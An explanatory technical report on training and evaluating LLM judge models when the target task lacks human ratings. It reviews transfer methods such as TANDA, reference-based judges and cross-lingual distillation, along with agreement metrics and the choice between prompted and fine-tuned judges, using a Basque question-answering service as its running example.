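# Training an LLM judge on human ratings from other tasks when the target task has none

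## The problem: a judge is needed and nobody has rated the outputs

A judge model is a language model that scores, classifies or compares texts in place of human raters. Developers use judge models because their systems produce more chatbot answers, summaries and translations than people can read. English has several public collections of human ratings that can be used to train or at least check a judge, but many other languages and specialist fields have few or none.

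Suppose a team runs a question-answering service in Basque and wants to know which of its answers are good. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found no public judgment datasets for Basque or even Spanish, and had to machine-translate English ones. So the team has thousands of answers and perhaps a written rubric, but no human ratings. It can pay people to rate the answers. It can use a prompted judge, which is a strong general model that grades from instructions alone. Or it can train a model on ratings that people gave on other tasks and hope that the skill carries over to Basque.

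### What a judge takes in and gives out

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function, $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where each $C$ is a candidate text and $R$ is the result. With one candidate, the result is a score (such as 4 out of 5) or a class (such as "toxic"). With two, it is usually a choice of the better one, and with more it can be a full ranking. Human judgments take the same forms, and this report calls all of them "ratings".

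A judge usually receives more than the candidate answer. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, each item also includes the instruction the answer responds to, a scoring rubric and a reference answer. The judge outputs a score from 1 to 5 with an explanation.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples. Here each example pairs everything the judge reads, $x$, with a human rating, $y$, and training lowers the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which makes the human rating a more probable output. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They had 9,615 chatbot replies, each scored by three annotators, and used the rounded mean score as the correct output. They kept the model frozen and trained only 32 vectors placed in front of its prompt.

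Before training, Llama 3.1 8B, one of Janusko and colleagues' models, partly reversed the toxicity scale. Its agreement with people was −0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance; reversing its scores raised that to 0.39. Replacing the short rubric with the longer guideline that the annotators had used brought agreement to 0.64 without training, and training brought it to about 0.75. Janusko and colleagues suggest that much of the gain is calibration: which end of the scale is good, where the boundary between a 3 and a 4 lies, and how much weight each cue should get. Their experiment can't separate calibration from new knowledge about toxicity. If they are right, a judge trained on ratings partly learns the habits of one group of raters, and those habits may be wrong for the next task.

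### Source, target, and two ways they can differ

The source task is the one that has ratings. The target task is the one the judge will work on, and its ratings are missing or scarce. The two tasks can differ in their texts or in the rating rule, and which of these differs matters a great deal.

Input shift is a difference between the texts the judge was trained on and the texts it must score. Suppose a judge is trained on human ratings of the factual accuracy of news summaries, then has to score summaries of cardiology reports by the same standard. Its training data included no examples of false statements about ejection fractions or drug doses.

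Labelling shift occurs when the people behind the source and target tasks would rate the same text by different rules. For example, suppose the source raters cared about correctness and gave a correct four-paragraph answer a 5. If the people behind the target task staff a telephone help line, they would give the same answer a 2 because it is too long.

Some labelling shifts are easy to catch. Janusko and colleagues tested their toxicity judges on a second dataset whose scale was reversed, with high numbers for toxic text, so they replaced every rating $y$ with $6 - y$ before comparing. Other shifts don't show up in the scale. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately under the same instructions. The largest judge Narayanan ran correlated at 0.55 with the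 experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, averaged over four qualities such as coherence and relevance.

The crowdworkers were not clicking at random, since a single crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The judge's size doesn't explain the failure either. Moving from a model of 0.5 billion parameters to one of 32 billion raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but did not improve agreement with the crowd. The experts' own average predicted the crowd's ratings as badly as the judge did, so even a judge that imitated the experts perfectly would have failed with the crowd. This is one dataset, and the experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores, so the cause could be the rating procedure as much as the raters, but either would do the same harm to a judge trained on borrowed ratings.

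Smaller shifts of this kind may be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three general-purpose LLM judges with human raters on seven sets of outputs scored on ordered levels. On six of the seven, all three judges gave lower scores on average than the raters did. Rating conventions missing from the rubric could produce that pattern, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

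### The formal setting

The Basque team's position has a standard form, which Peng, Zhang and Huang (2019), in *Weighed Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Analysis*, state compactly. There is a set of rated source examples and a set of unrated target inputs:

$$D_S = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n} \sim P_S(x, y), \qquad D_T = \{x_j\}_{j=1}^{m} \sim P_T(x).$$

The aim is a judge $f$ with a small expected error on the target, where $\ell$ is whatever penalty applies to a wrong score:

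$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_T}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

The difficulty is plain from the notation. The error that matters is an average over target ratings, and $D_T$ contains none.

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Input shift changes the first and labelling shift changes the second. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, use the older names, covariate shift and concept shift, and rewrite the target error as an average over source examples, each with a weight:

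$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_S}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\cdot\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\cdot\frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If only the texts differ, the last ratio equals 1 and drops out. The remaining ratio asks how much more typical a text is of the target than of the source, and one can estimate that from unrated texts. So under pure input shift it is possible to estimate the target error without a single target rating, provided the source contains texts that look at least somewhat like the target's. (It won't help much if every source text is in English and every target text in Basque.)

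Under labelling shift the last ratio remains, and estimating it requires rated target texts. Kouw and Loog likewise say that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data.

Unlike the classifiers in that literature, judge models can read a rubric, which states in words something about $P_T(y \mid x)$. How much the rubric helps depends on how closely the raters follow it. The two SummEval panels barely agreed with each other, even though they had the same instructions.

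### No ratings, ratings for testing only, or a few for everything

"We have no ratings for this task" can describe three different situations, and confusing them leads people to expect too much from published results.

The Basque team faces the strictest case, in which nobody has rated any target output. The team can train a judge, but it has no direct way to find out whether the judge works. People do deploy judges like this. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers that used LLM judges in work on several languages or on low-resource ones. Eight of them reported no check against human or gold-standard labels, and three of those eight were judging outputs in low-resource languages. The 23 papers that did report a check did not always cover every language they used. For example, one judge of dialogue coherence worked in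 five languages but was tested against human ratings only in English.

Researchers usually have ratings for the target task, but they keep them out of training and use them to measure the result. Zubiaga and colleagues trained judges on 100,000 responses with scores that originally came from GPT models rather than people. They then tested the judges on FLASK, a benchmark of 2,000 items with human ratings that were not used in training. Most published experiments on transfer use target ratings only for testing, because researchers need those ratings to have a result to report.

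That would be harmless if researchers used the test ratings only for the final measurement, but they often use them to choose the model too. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) points out that most papers on adapting without target labels use those labels to choose which saved version of the model to keep. That paper is about image recognition, but similar choices occur in judge research. For their main comparison, Janusko and colleagues started training from two initial settings and reported whichever scored better on the test set. A team with no ratings can't make that choice, so it should treat such figures as closer to the best it could hope for than to what it will get.

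*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) raises the objection that anyone who has target labels for choosing a model could train on them instead. This applies to the remaining case, where a team must use the same few target ratings, say a hundred, for training, correction and testing. A hundred is not many for fine-tuning. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead leaves the judge unchanged and fits a small statistical correction to its outputs. Even a plain logistic regression, fitted on a small number of human labels, beat the raw judgments on every dataset. TANDA, the classic two-step fine-tuning method, also needs target labels for its second step, so the Basque team can't use it as it stands.

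### Measuring agreement with people

Measuring a judge by its agreement with human ratings is called meta-evaluation. Common measures of agreement can give very different results for the same judge. In an invented example, people and a judge each score five answers from 1 to 10, and a service will publish any answer that deserves at least a 4.

| Answer | Human score | Judge's score | Error | Squared error |
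|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With $h$ for the human scores and $s$ for the judge's,

$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i - \bar h)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar h)^2 \sum (s_i - \bar s)^2}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = 0.9.$$

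Kendall correlation depends only on order. Five answers make ten pairs. The judge orders nine of them as the raters do and reverses one (C and D), which gives $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. Spearman correlation, also used in this literature, is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. The judge is excellent by any of these measures.

The mean squared error is the average of the last column, $82/5 = 16.4$. By this measure, the judge is much worse than a program that gives every answer a 3 without reading it, which would have an error of 2. Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which here is $16 + 0.4$. Nearly all of it arises because the judge scores answers about four points too high, and correlation ignores a constant offset like this.

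Accuracy is the share of items that the judge gets exactly right, here none of five. On the publish-or-not decision, accuracy is two of five, because the judge passes everything. Precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that deserved it (two of five), and recall is the share of deserving answers that it accepted (both of them). Raising the judge's pass mark can raise precision but lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all pass marks. A common way to compute it is to go down the judge's ranking and average the precision at each deserving answer. Here precision is 1 at E and 2/3 at D, which averages to 0.83. A random ranking of a large set would score roughly the share of deserving answers, here 0.4.

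Now subtract 4 from every score the judge gave.

| Measure | Judge as it is | After subtracting 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean squared error | 16.4 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy, exact score | 0 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy, publish or not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Precision | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.5 |

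The fix is trivial once you know that the number is 4, but finding that out requires a few ratings from the target task, which the Basque team doesn't have.

Real judges show the same split. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small judges score 300 responses from 0 to 100. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, scored them 23 points too high on average. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested how well 54 judges rate the accuracy of answers. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures actual agreement and corrects for chance.

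Accuracy can also mislead when one score is very common. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always guessing the same score matched the human label 60% of the time, while the best of their three LLM judges matched it 54.6% of the time. If 95% of outputs are fine, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no faults. Precision and recall on the faulty class are therefore better measures when faults are rare.

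It also matters whether agreement is measured on single texts or on whole systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) makes this distinction in machine translation, where much of this practice comes from. A system's score is averaged over many texts, which cancels much of the noise, so a judge can be good enough to pick the better of two systems and still be unreliable on individual answers.

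The choice of measure can decide whether fine-tuning looks worthwhile. When Zubiaga and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on the English version of FLASK, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.301 to 0.393, but its mean squared error worsened from 3.161 to 3.840. The fine-tuned model is better for picking the best of several answers, where only the order counts, but it may well be worse for a service with a fixed pass mark.

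## The two-step method and its origin in answer selection

The two-step method comes from answer sentence selection, a task in which only the order of the scores matters. A system gets a question and a set of candidate sentences, usually from a search engine, and has to pick one that answers the question. In *TANDA*, Garg, Vu and Moschitti (2019) fine-tuned models twice, first on a large general dataset and then on a smaller one from the target. They called these steps "transfer" and "adapt", which gave TANDA its name.

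Their models are long outdated, but the experiments are still useful because they compare training on target labels alone, on source labels alone (which is all the Basque team has), and on the two in sequence, using the same test questions.

### Answer selection as a kind of judging

For a question $q$ and candidates $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the model estimates $p(q, s_i)$, the probability that $s_i$ correctly answers $q$, and the system returns the candidate with the highest value. BERT, one of the language models that Garg and colleagues used, reads the question and one candidate together and turns the pair into a vector $x$. A small layer on top converts the vector into probabilities for "incorrect" and "correct":

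$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W \tanh(x) + B).$$

This is a judge model of the simplest kind, with one candidate, two classes and no rubric.

Its task is easier than most judging for two reasons. The first is the measure, mean average precision, which averages the precision at each correct sentence in a question's ranking, then averages the results over all questions. Each question has its own ranking, so scores that are far too high on one question and far too low on the next don't lower the result.

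The benchmarks also leave out questions with no correct candidate. This removes 390 of the 633 test questions in WikiQA, a set of search queries with candidate sentences from Wikipedia. The model therefore never has to reject every candidate for a question, as a judge with a pass mark often must.

### Making source labels out of another task's annotations

No large source dataset existed, so Garg and colleagues made one from Natural Questions, a Google reading comprehension dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia page. Annotators had marked the paragraph that contains the answer and, within it, the short phrase that gives the answer. Garg and colleagues split the pages into sentences, labelled each sentence by two tests, and called the result ASNQ.

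| In the answer paragraph? | Contains the short answer? | Training pairs | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19,446,120 | Incorrect |
| No | Yes | 428,122 | Incorrect |
| Yes | No | 442,140 | Incorrect |
| Yes | Yes | 61,186 | Correct |

For the question "What is the highest mountain in France called?", the correct sentence is the one where annotators marked "Mont Blanc" as the answer. Another sentence in the same paragraph, about skiing on the Mont Blanc massif, also contains those words, but it counts as incorrect because annotators didn't mark them there.

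Only 0.3% of the pairs are correct, and most of the incorrect ones are easy. Garg and colleagues tried training BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT, on one kind of incorrect sentence at a time. It scored 0.881 on WikiQA with only the 442,140 near misses from the answer paragraph, almost matching the 0.884 it scored with all 20 million pairs, which is about forty times as much data. It scored 0.751 with only the accidental matches from elsewhere on the page. (The paper's written list and its table of counts number two of the kinds in opposite order, and these descriptions follow the table.)

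### The two steps and what each adds

The transfer step fine-tunes the whole model on ASNQ for up to nine passes, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The adapt step then fine-tunes the resulting model on the target's labelled pairs for up to three passes, at $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the earlier rate. The lower rate is meant to fit the model to the target without undoing what it learned from ASNQ.

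Garg and colleagues tested this on WikiQA and on TREC-QA, an older benchmark built from a question-answering competition. The scores are mean average precision.

| Model and test set | Target data only | Source data only | Source, then target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, WikiQA | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.893 |
| BERT-Base, TREC-QA | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.912 |
| BERT-Large, WikiQA | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
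| BERT-Large, TREC-QA | 0.904 | 0.824 | 0.912 |

On WikiQA, a model trained only on the source data beat one trained only on WikiQA labels, and adapting the source-trained BERT-Base to those labels raised its score by only another 0.009. On TREC-QA, the source-only model did worse than the target-only one, and the adapt step added 0.089. A larger model barely helped the source-only score on TREC-QA, which rose from 0.823 with BERT-Base to 0.824 with BERT-Large.

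Garg and colleagues' explanation is that ASNQ and WikiQA both take their answers from Wikipedia, while TREC's questions come from a significantly different domain, so the input shift is small for WikiQA and large for TREC-QA. This is probably right but incomplete. The target-only models were trained on only 8,672 pairs in WikiQA but 53,417 in TREC-QA, so source-only training was compared with a weaker baseline on WikiQA.

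Sharing Wikipedia as a text source isn't enough for good transfer, either. Garg and colleagues also tried training on QNLI, which has 105,000 training pairs made from another reading-comprehension dataset, SQuAD. SQuAD is also built on Wikipedia, but its questions came from crowdworkers who could see the paragraph, rather than from people using a search engine. BERT-Base trained on QNLI alone scored 0.760 on WikiQA, compared with 0.884 for ASNQ and 0.813 for WikiQA's own small training set. QNLI is also about 200 times smaller than ASNQ, so the origin of the questions may not fully explain the gap.

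The QNLI results also show that a source-only score can be a poor guide to how well a model will adapt. On TREC-QA, the models trained on QNLI and ASNQ scored almost the same before the adapt step (0.820 and 0.823), but after it the QNLI model reached 0.863 and the ASNQ model reached 0.912.

These test sets are small. TREC-QA has 68 test questions, so the 0.034 by which target-only training beat source-only training for BERT-Base is equivalent to about two questions going from a score of zero to a perfect score. The 0.089 gain from the adapt step is equivalent to about six.

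### The source-only figures used target labels too

Garg and colleagues used target labels to help select even their source-only models, including the one that scored 0.884 on WikiQA, so a team without ratings can't treat the source-only column as a forecast. They stopped training early in both steps by measuring each saved version on the target's development set and keeping the best. This set is a labelled portion kept apart from the training and test data, and it has about 1,100 pairs in each benchmark. They chose among ten combinations of learning rates in the same way. Musgrave and colleagues criticized this practice in image recognition. Garg and colleagues don't report source-only results obtained without target labels.

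Cleaner evidence comes from Rücklé, Pfeiffer and Gurevych (2020), in *MultiCQA*. They trained models on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, for a fixed 20 passes with no early stopping, and tested them on nine benchmarks. Part of the training needed no labels, because the model only had to match a question's title to its body. The rest used answers that askers had accepted and questions that users had marked as duplicates. (The choice of data mixture did follow results on the benchmarks, which is a milder form of the same problem.)

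Five of the benchmarks came from forums that Rücklé and colleagues had kept out of training: travel, cooking, Apple products, academia and aviation. On all five, a RoBERTa-Large model trained only on other forums picked the right answer more often than the same model trained on the target forum, by 4 to 8 percentage points. In aviation, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the model trained on that forum. Each target forum had only 3,000 to 6,000 training questions. The "correct" answer was always the one the asker had accepted, so the forums differed in little but topic, which is close to pure input shift.

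Source-only training lost on two other answer-selection benchmarks, one on insurance and one on Wikipedia passages. The insurance result (41.9% against 44.9%) may understate the source-only model's performance, because in 30 of the 50 errors that Rücklé and colleagues read, the model had picked a relevant text that the dataset failed to mark as correct. Further training on target data gave the best result on all nine benchmarks.

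Topical closeness did not reliably predict which source would transfer best. The five forums that transferred best to the Wikipedia passages included one about the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not the history forum, which was the closest in topic.

### Merged data and wrong labels

An alternative to two steps is to pool the data and train once. Garg and colleagues tried this with BERT-Base on TREC-QA and scored 0.898, compared with 0.912 for training in sequence. They take this as evidence for sequential fine-tuning, but on 68 questions the gap amounts to about one question. The pooled run also gave TREC-QA no extra weight, although ASNQ has about 380 times as many pairs. They thought a well-weighted mixture might do about as well, but that finding the weights would be awkward. The sequence has a more certain practical advantage, which is that a team can run the compute-heavy transfer step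 once and reuse the result for each new target.

Garg and colleagues also repeated the comparison with BERT-Base after flipping 10% or 20% of the labels in the target training data. These tests matter more to anyone thinking of replacing human ratings with cheap ones.

| Labels flipped | WikiQA, target only | WikiQA, both steps | TREC-QA, target only | TREC-QA, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.813 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
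| 10% | 0.775 | 0.876 | 0.826 | 0.896 |
| 20% | 0.629 | 0.870 | 0.738 | 0.891 |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the model without a transfer step lost 22.6% of its score on WikiQA, while the model with one lost 2.6%. Garg and colleagues rightly present this as robustness. But the source-only model had scored 0.884 on WikiQA, and adapting it on noisy labels lowered that score even when only 10% of the labels were wrong. On TREC-QA, where the source data is a poor fit, adapting on noisy labels still raised the score from 0.823 to 0.891.

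The flips were also random, and random errors partly cancel out. Machine-generated labels tend to be wrong in the same direction, and this experiment provides little evidence about such errors.

Garg and colleagues also used real noisy data from Amazon's Alexa assistant. Annotators had labelled 134,765 training pairs in a hurry, and an estimated 20–25% of the labels were wrong. The three test sets had more careful labels. The figures below show how often BERT-Base ranked a correct sentence first.

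| Test set | Alexa data only | ASNQ only | ASNQ, then Alexa data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, questions from Natural Questions | 49.8% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Sample 2, Alexa users' questions | 52.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| Sample 3, Alexa users' questions, other search engine | 41.9% | 44.2% | 49.4% |

Using both steps together worked best every time. Which single step was better depended on how well the "target" data matched the test. The Alexa training data came from much the same pipeline as Sample 2, and training on it alone clearly beat training on ASNQ alone on that sample. In Sample 3, the questions still came from Alexa users, but a commercial search engine supplied the candidates, and the Alexa data no longer had an advantage. For a judge, this suggests that ratings of last year's system may not count as target ratings once the system has changed.

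### Letting a reference answer stand in for a label

Later work on answer selection looked for ways to get labels without annotators. Vu and Moschitti (2020) built AVA, which would now be called a reference-based judge. It takes a question $q$, a reference answer $r$ known to be correct and a new answer $t$, and predicts whether $t$ is also correct.

Its training data needed no new annotation. For each question with correct answers $C_q$ and incorrect answers $\overline{C_q}$, Vu and Moschitti paired every correct answer, as the reference, with every other answer:

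$$\text{positives: } (r, t) \in C_q \times C_q,\ r \neq t; \qquad \text{negatives: } (r, t) \in C_q \times \overline{C_q}.$$

A question with 10 correct and 90 incorrect answers yields 90 positive and 900 negative examples. The 533,659 training examples produced this way cover only 245 annotated questions.

The best version of AVA reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.747. This is only modestly better than the 0.68 that a program would score by accepting every answer, since 52% of the answers in the test set are correct.

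The same version did worse in transfer, scoring 0.419 on the web test when Vu and Moschitti trained it on pairs from Natural Questions instead of their own web data. (This follows the headings of their results table, but their text describes the columns differently.) They attribute the gap to dataset size, but the Natural Questions set was not much smaller, at 459,013 examples, and it had ten times as many questions.

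A likelier cause is the share of correct answers, which was 6% in the Natural Questions training data and 52% in the test data. A model trained on mostly incorrect answers learns to label most answers incorrect. The simplest baseline, a linear classifier, scored exactly 0 after that training, which means it recognized no correct answers. If this is the cause, much of the loss in performance comes from a poorly placed decision threshold rather than an inability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but adjusting the threshold requires labels from the target task.

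AVA did better at comparing whole systems. On TREC-QA, it ranked six systems by how often their top answer was correct, and its ranking exactly matched the one from human labels. Vu and Moschitti had set its threshold for this test using labelled development data from the target task. On eight closely matched systems answering live users' questions, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the human ranking.

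Krishnamurthy, Vu and Moschitti (2021), in *Reference-based Weak Supervision for Answer Sentence Selection using Web Data*, used AVA to produce labels in bulk. Their pipeline takes a question with one reference answer, retrieves sentences from the web, and has AVA label them with a cut-off of 0.9. When used alone for the transfer step, these labels worked less well than labels derived from Natural Questions. Combining the two often helped, though the better order differed between WikiQA and TREC-QA. Krishnamurthy and colleagues still adapted on human target labels afterwards, so the AVA labels replaced source ratings, not the target ratings the Basque team lacks. The team could run the same pipeline on its own questions if it wrote a reference answer for each. That may well take less work than rating dozens of candidates per question, but the paper doesn't include a test of the pipeline used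 that way.

Two follow-ups gave the evaluator several references, including some labeled as incorrect. *Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators* (2023) used such an evaluator to train a system that writes answers. *SQUARE* (2023) called evaluating answers to new questions without a reference a "challenging open problem". Prompted judges are now routinely used for this, with the mixed agreement that Narayanan and Tiwari measured.

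### Adapting with unlabelled target texts

In *Learning to Answer Subjective, Specific Product-Related Queries using Customer Reviews*, Das, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a model to find customer reviews that answer a question. They had labelled question–answer pairs from Amazon but no labelled reviews for training. The model learned from the labelled pairs whether an answer fits its question, and at the same time learned to tell answers from reviews using both kinds of text. They reversed the training signal from the second task so that the model would drop features that distinguish reviews from answers and keep features that work for both.

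Accuracy on reviews rose from 50.11% to 77.17%, but this result isn't evidence that the method works. A program that always answered "not relevant" would have done slightly better, because 77.22% of the review pairs in the test are negative. Das and colleagues also report a precision of 64% and a recall of 52%. On the usual reading, these describe the relevant reviews in the same test, but accuracy would then be about 82%, not 77.17%.

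### Carrying the labels into another language

The work closest to the Basque team's problem extends answer selection from English to other languages. In *Datasets for Multilingual Answer Sentence Selection*, Gabburo, Campese and colleagues (2024) machine-translated ASNQ, WikiQA and TREC-QA into five European languages and repeated the two-step training in each. The translations needed cleaning. For example, "Kusumanjali Prakashan", which looks like a publisher's name, came out in German as "I am a good person".

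They tested the models on a separate translation of WikiQA. In German, mean average precision was 0.779 with target data only, 0.844 with source data only and 0.868 with both. Source-only training beat target-only training in all five languages, and in Italian it also slightly beat training on both (0.830 against 0.820). Because the test data is translated from WikiQA, these results show that the earlier WikiQA pattern holds in translation, but not that it holds for questions people ask in German.

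Gupta, Chadha and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Distillation for Answer Sentence Selection in Low-Resource Languages*, did test native questions, in languages from Finnish to Swahili. They started from an English model trained with TANDA, the teacher. For each unlabelled pair in, say, Swahili, they translated the pair into English, had the teacher score the translation, and trained a student model on the Swahili original to give the same probabilities. With $z_T$ and $z_S$ for the raw outputs of teacher and student, the loss is

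$$\mathcal{L} = \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_T/\tau),\ \mathrm{softmax}(z_S/\tau)\big),$$

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and the temperature $\tau$ softens both. The student thus learns that a candidate is 70% likely to be correct, where a human label would only say yes or no. The method assumes that a correct answer in one language is a correct answer in the other, so it deals with input shift and has nothing to offer against labelling shift.

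Training on the teacher's scores worked about as well as training on human labels. For the largest student, trained on all the languages together, the teacher's scores gave better results than human labels in Indonesian and Korean, worse results in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese and Swahili, and the same results in Russian. In Korean, the top-ranked sentence was correct 83.4% of the time with the teacher's scores and 80.5% with human labels. In Finnish, the figures were 68.8% and 72.3%. Gupta and colleagues chose the temperature on labelled development data, so here too the method used a few target labels.

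They also ran a baseline with no training in the target language. It translated each test question and its candidates into English and gave them to the English teacher. In Finnish this scored 69.2%, slightly better than the student. The student was ahead by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points in Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Swahili. Training a new model is therefore only a modest improvement for a team that can afford to translate every answer it judges.

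## The first decision: fine-tune, or prompt a stronger model

Before looking for ratings to borrow, the Basque team should ask whether it could prompt a stronger model instead. The study closest to the team's situation, by Zubiaga and colleagues, compares prompted and fine-tuned judges in English, Spanish and Basque.

### What training did to a small judge and a large one

Zubiaga and colleagues trained their judges on the Feedback Collection, the 100,000 scored responses mentioned earlier, in English and in machine translation. One judge was Latxa, a Basque-proficient version of Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They updated all of its weights over three passes through the data and kept the saved version with the lowest loss on held-out source data. Selecting a version this way requires no target ratings, so the Basque team could do it too.

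The two tests are RECON and FLASK. For RECON, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 500 items and then wrote answers meant to earn a particular score, which counts as the correct one. The training data was made in much the same way. For FLASK, three people scored each answer, and the most common score counts as correct. The results below are for Latxa after training on all three languages together.

| Judge and test | Correlation, prompted | Correlation, fine-tuned | Squared error, prompted | Squared error, fine-tuned |
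|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RECON, English | 0.526 | 0.841 | 1.978 | 0.716 |
| 70B, RECON, English | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.470 |
| 8B, FLASK, English | 0.301 | 0.393 | 3.161 | 3.840 |
| 70B, FLASK, English | 0.594 | 0.440 | 1.476 | 3.016 |
| 8B, FLASK, Basque | 0.213 | 0.308 | 3.352 | 3.042 |
| 70B, FLASK, Basque | 0.424 | 0.336 | 2.502 | 2.077 |

On RECON, fine-tuning appears to work for both the small and the large judge. On FLASK, it helped the small judge but hurt the large one, and the fine-tuned small judge still scored well below the large judge without fine-tuning. GPT-5.2, with only a prompt, scored 0.684 in English and 0.606 in Basque. The Basque score is nearly twice what either fine-tuned Latxa model achieved.

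The squared errors on FLASK rose at both model sizes in English, and in Spanish too. For the 70B model, Zubiaga and colleagues traced this to a drift towards the top of the scale. When only prompted, the model tended to score lower than people did, but during fine-tuning it gave more 5s with each pass over the training data. The drift may also explain why the errors fell in Basque. If the prompted judge was scoring Basque answers much too low, pushing its scores up would bring them closer to the human ones on average, even while it got worse at telling good answers from bad.

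On FLASK, which has a separate score for each quality, the 70B judge improved a little on conciseness, readability and insightfulness. It got worse on logical correctness, factuality, harmlessness and "metacognition", which is whether an answer makes clear what is uncertain or unknown. So training helped mostly with style and hurt where the judge needs knowledge or reasoning, which is a bad tradeoff for a question-answering service.

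Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to judge well, so training could improve it, while the large model was already competent and mainly learned to give high scores. This fits their results, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports a similar pattern in far smaller models. Li and Wagle trained models on human-annotated datasets to choose among listed options, then tested them on 231 mixed decisions. Training only on sorting customer requests by intent lowered a 4B model's accuracy from 81.4% to 74.9%, and a 0.6B model's from 56.7% to 53.7%. With reasoning questions added to the training data, the 0.6B model finished 2.2 points above its original accuracy (about five items), but the 4B model was still 4.3 points below its own.

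In that experiment, only the 4B model was already good enough at the target task for fine-tuning to make it worse. The number of parameters probably matters less than how good the model already is at the task compared with how good the source data can make it.

### The language of the ratings and the language of the model

The team can translate its source ratings into Basque or use a model that already handles Basque. Zubiaga and colleagues compared these options on the Basque version of RECON. The Basque model Latxa 8B, trained on the English data, reached a correlation of 0.760, compared with 0.717 for a general Llama 8B trained on the Basque translation.

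The model-by-model results, which differ slightly from that headline comparison, suggest why. The language of the training data made almost no difference for Latxa (0.765 with English, 0.761 with Basque) but a large difference for the general Llama (0.556 with English, 0.683 with Basque). Translating the ratings seems worthwhile only when the model is weak in the target language. Both models did best when trained on all three languages at once (0.805 for Latxa, 0.732 for Llama).

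It is unclear how much of Latxa's 0.760 came from training, because one of the paper's tables lists the prompted Latxa 8B at 0.745 on this test and another lists it at 0.460. The reference scores also came from GPT-4o, so the comparison may not hold for human ratings.

A setting that does better on data similar to the training tasks can do more harm on a new task. Zubiaga and colleagues trained judges with rubrics either left in English or translated. When the test rubrics were in English, the judges trained on English rubrics did better on RECON, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.56, so the team kept the rubrics in English for later experiments. On FLASK, however, those judges gave more extreme scores, and their squared error was 4.42, compared with 2.96 for judges trained on translated rubrics. A team without target ratings could not have detected this difference.

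### How far to trust the result

The training scores came from GPT models and the FLASK scores from people, so the experiment mixes input shift with labelling shift. It can't show whether 100,000 human ratings would have been as harmful. In addition, the Spanish and Basque versions of FLASK are machine translations of items that people scored in English.

The paper also reports two values for the prompted Latxa 70B on English FLASK, 0.594 in one table and 0.524 in another. Both are higher than the fine-tuned judge's 0.440, but the gap could be 0.15 or 0.08.

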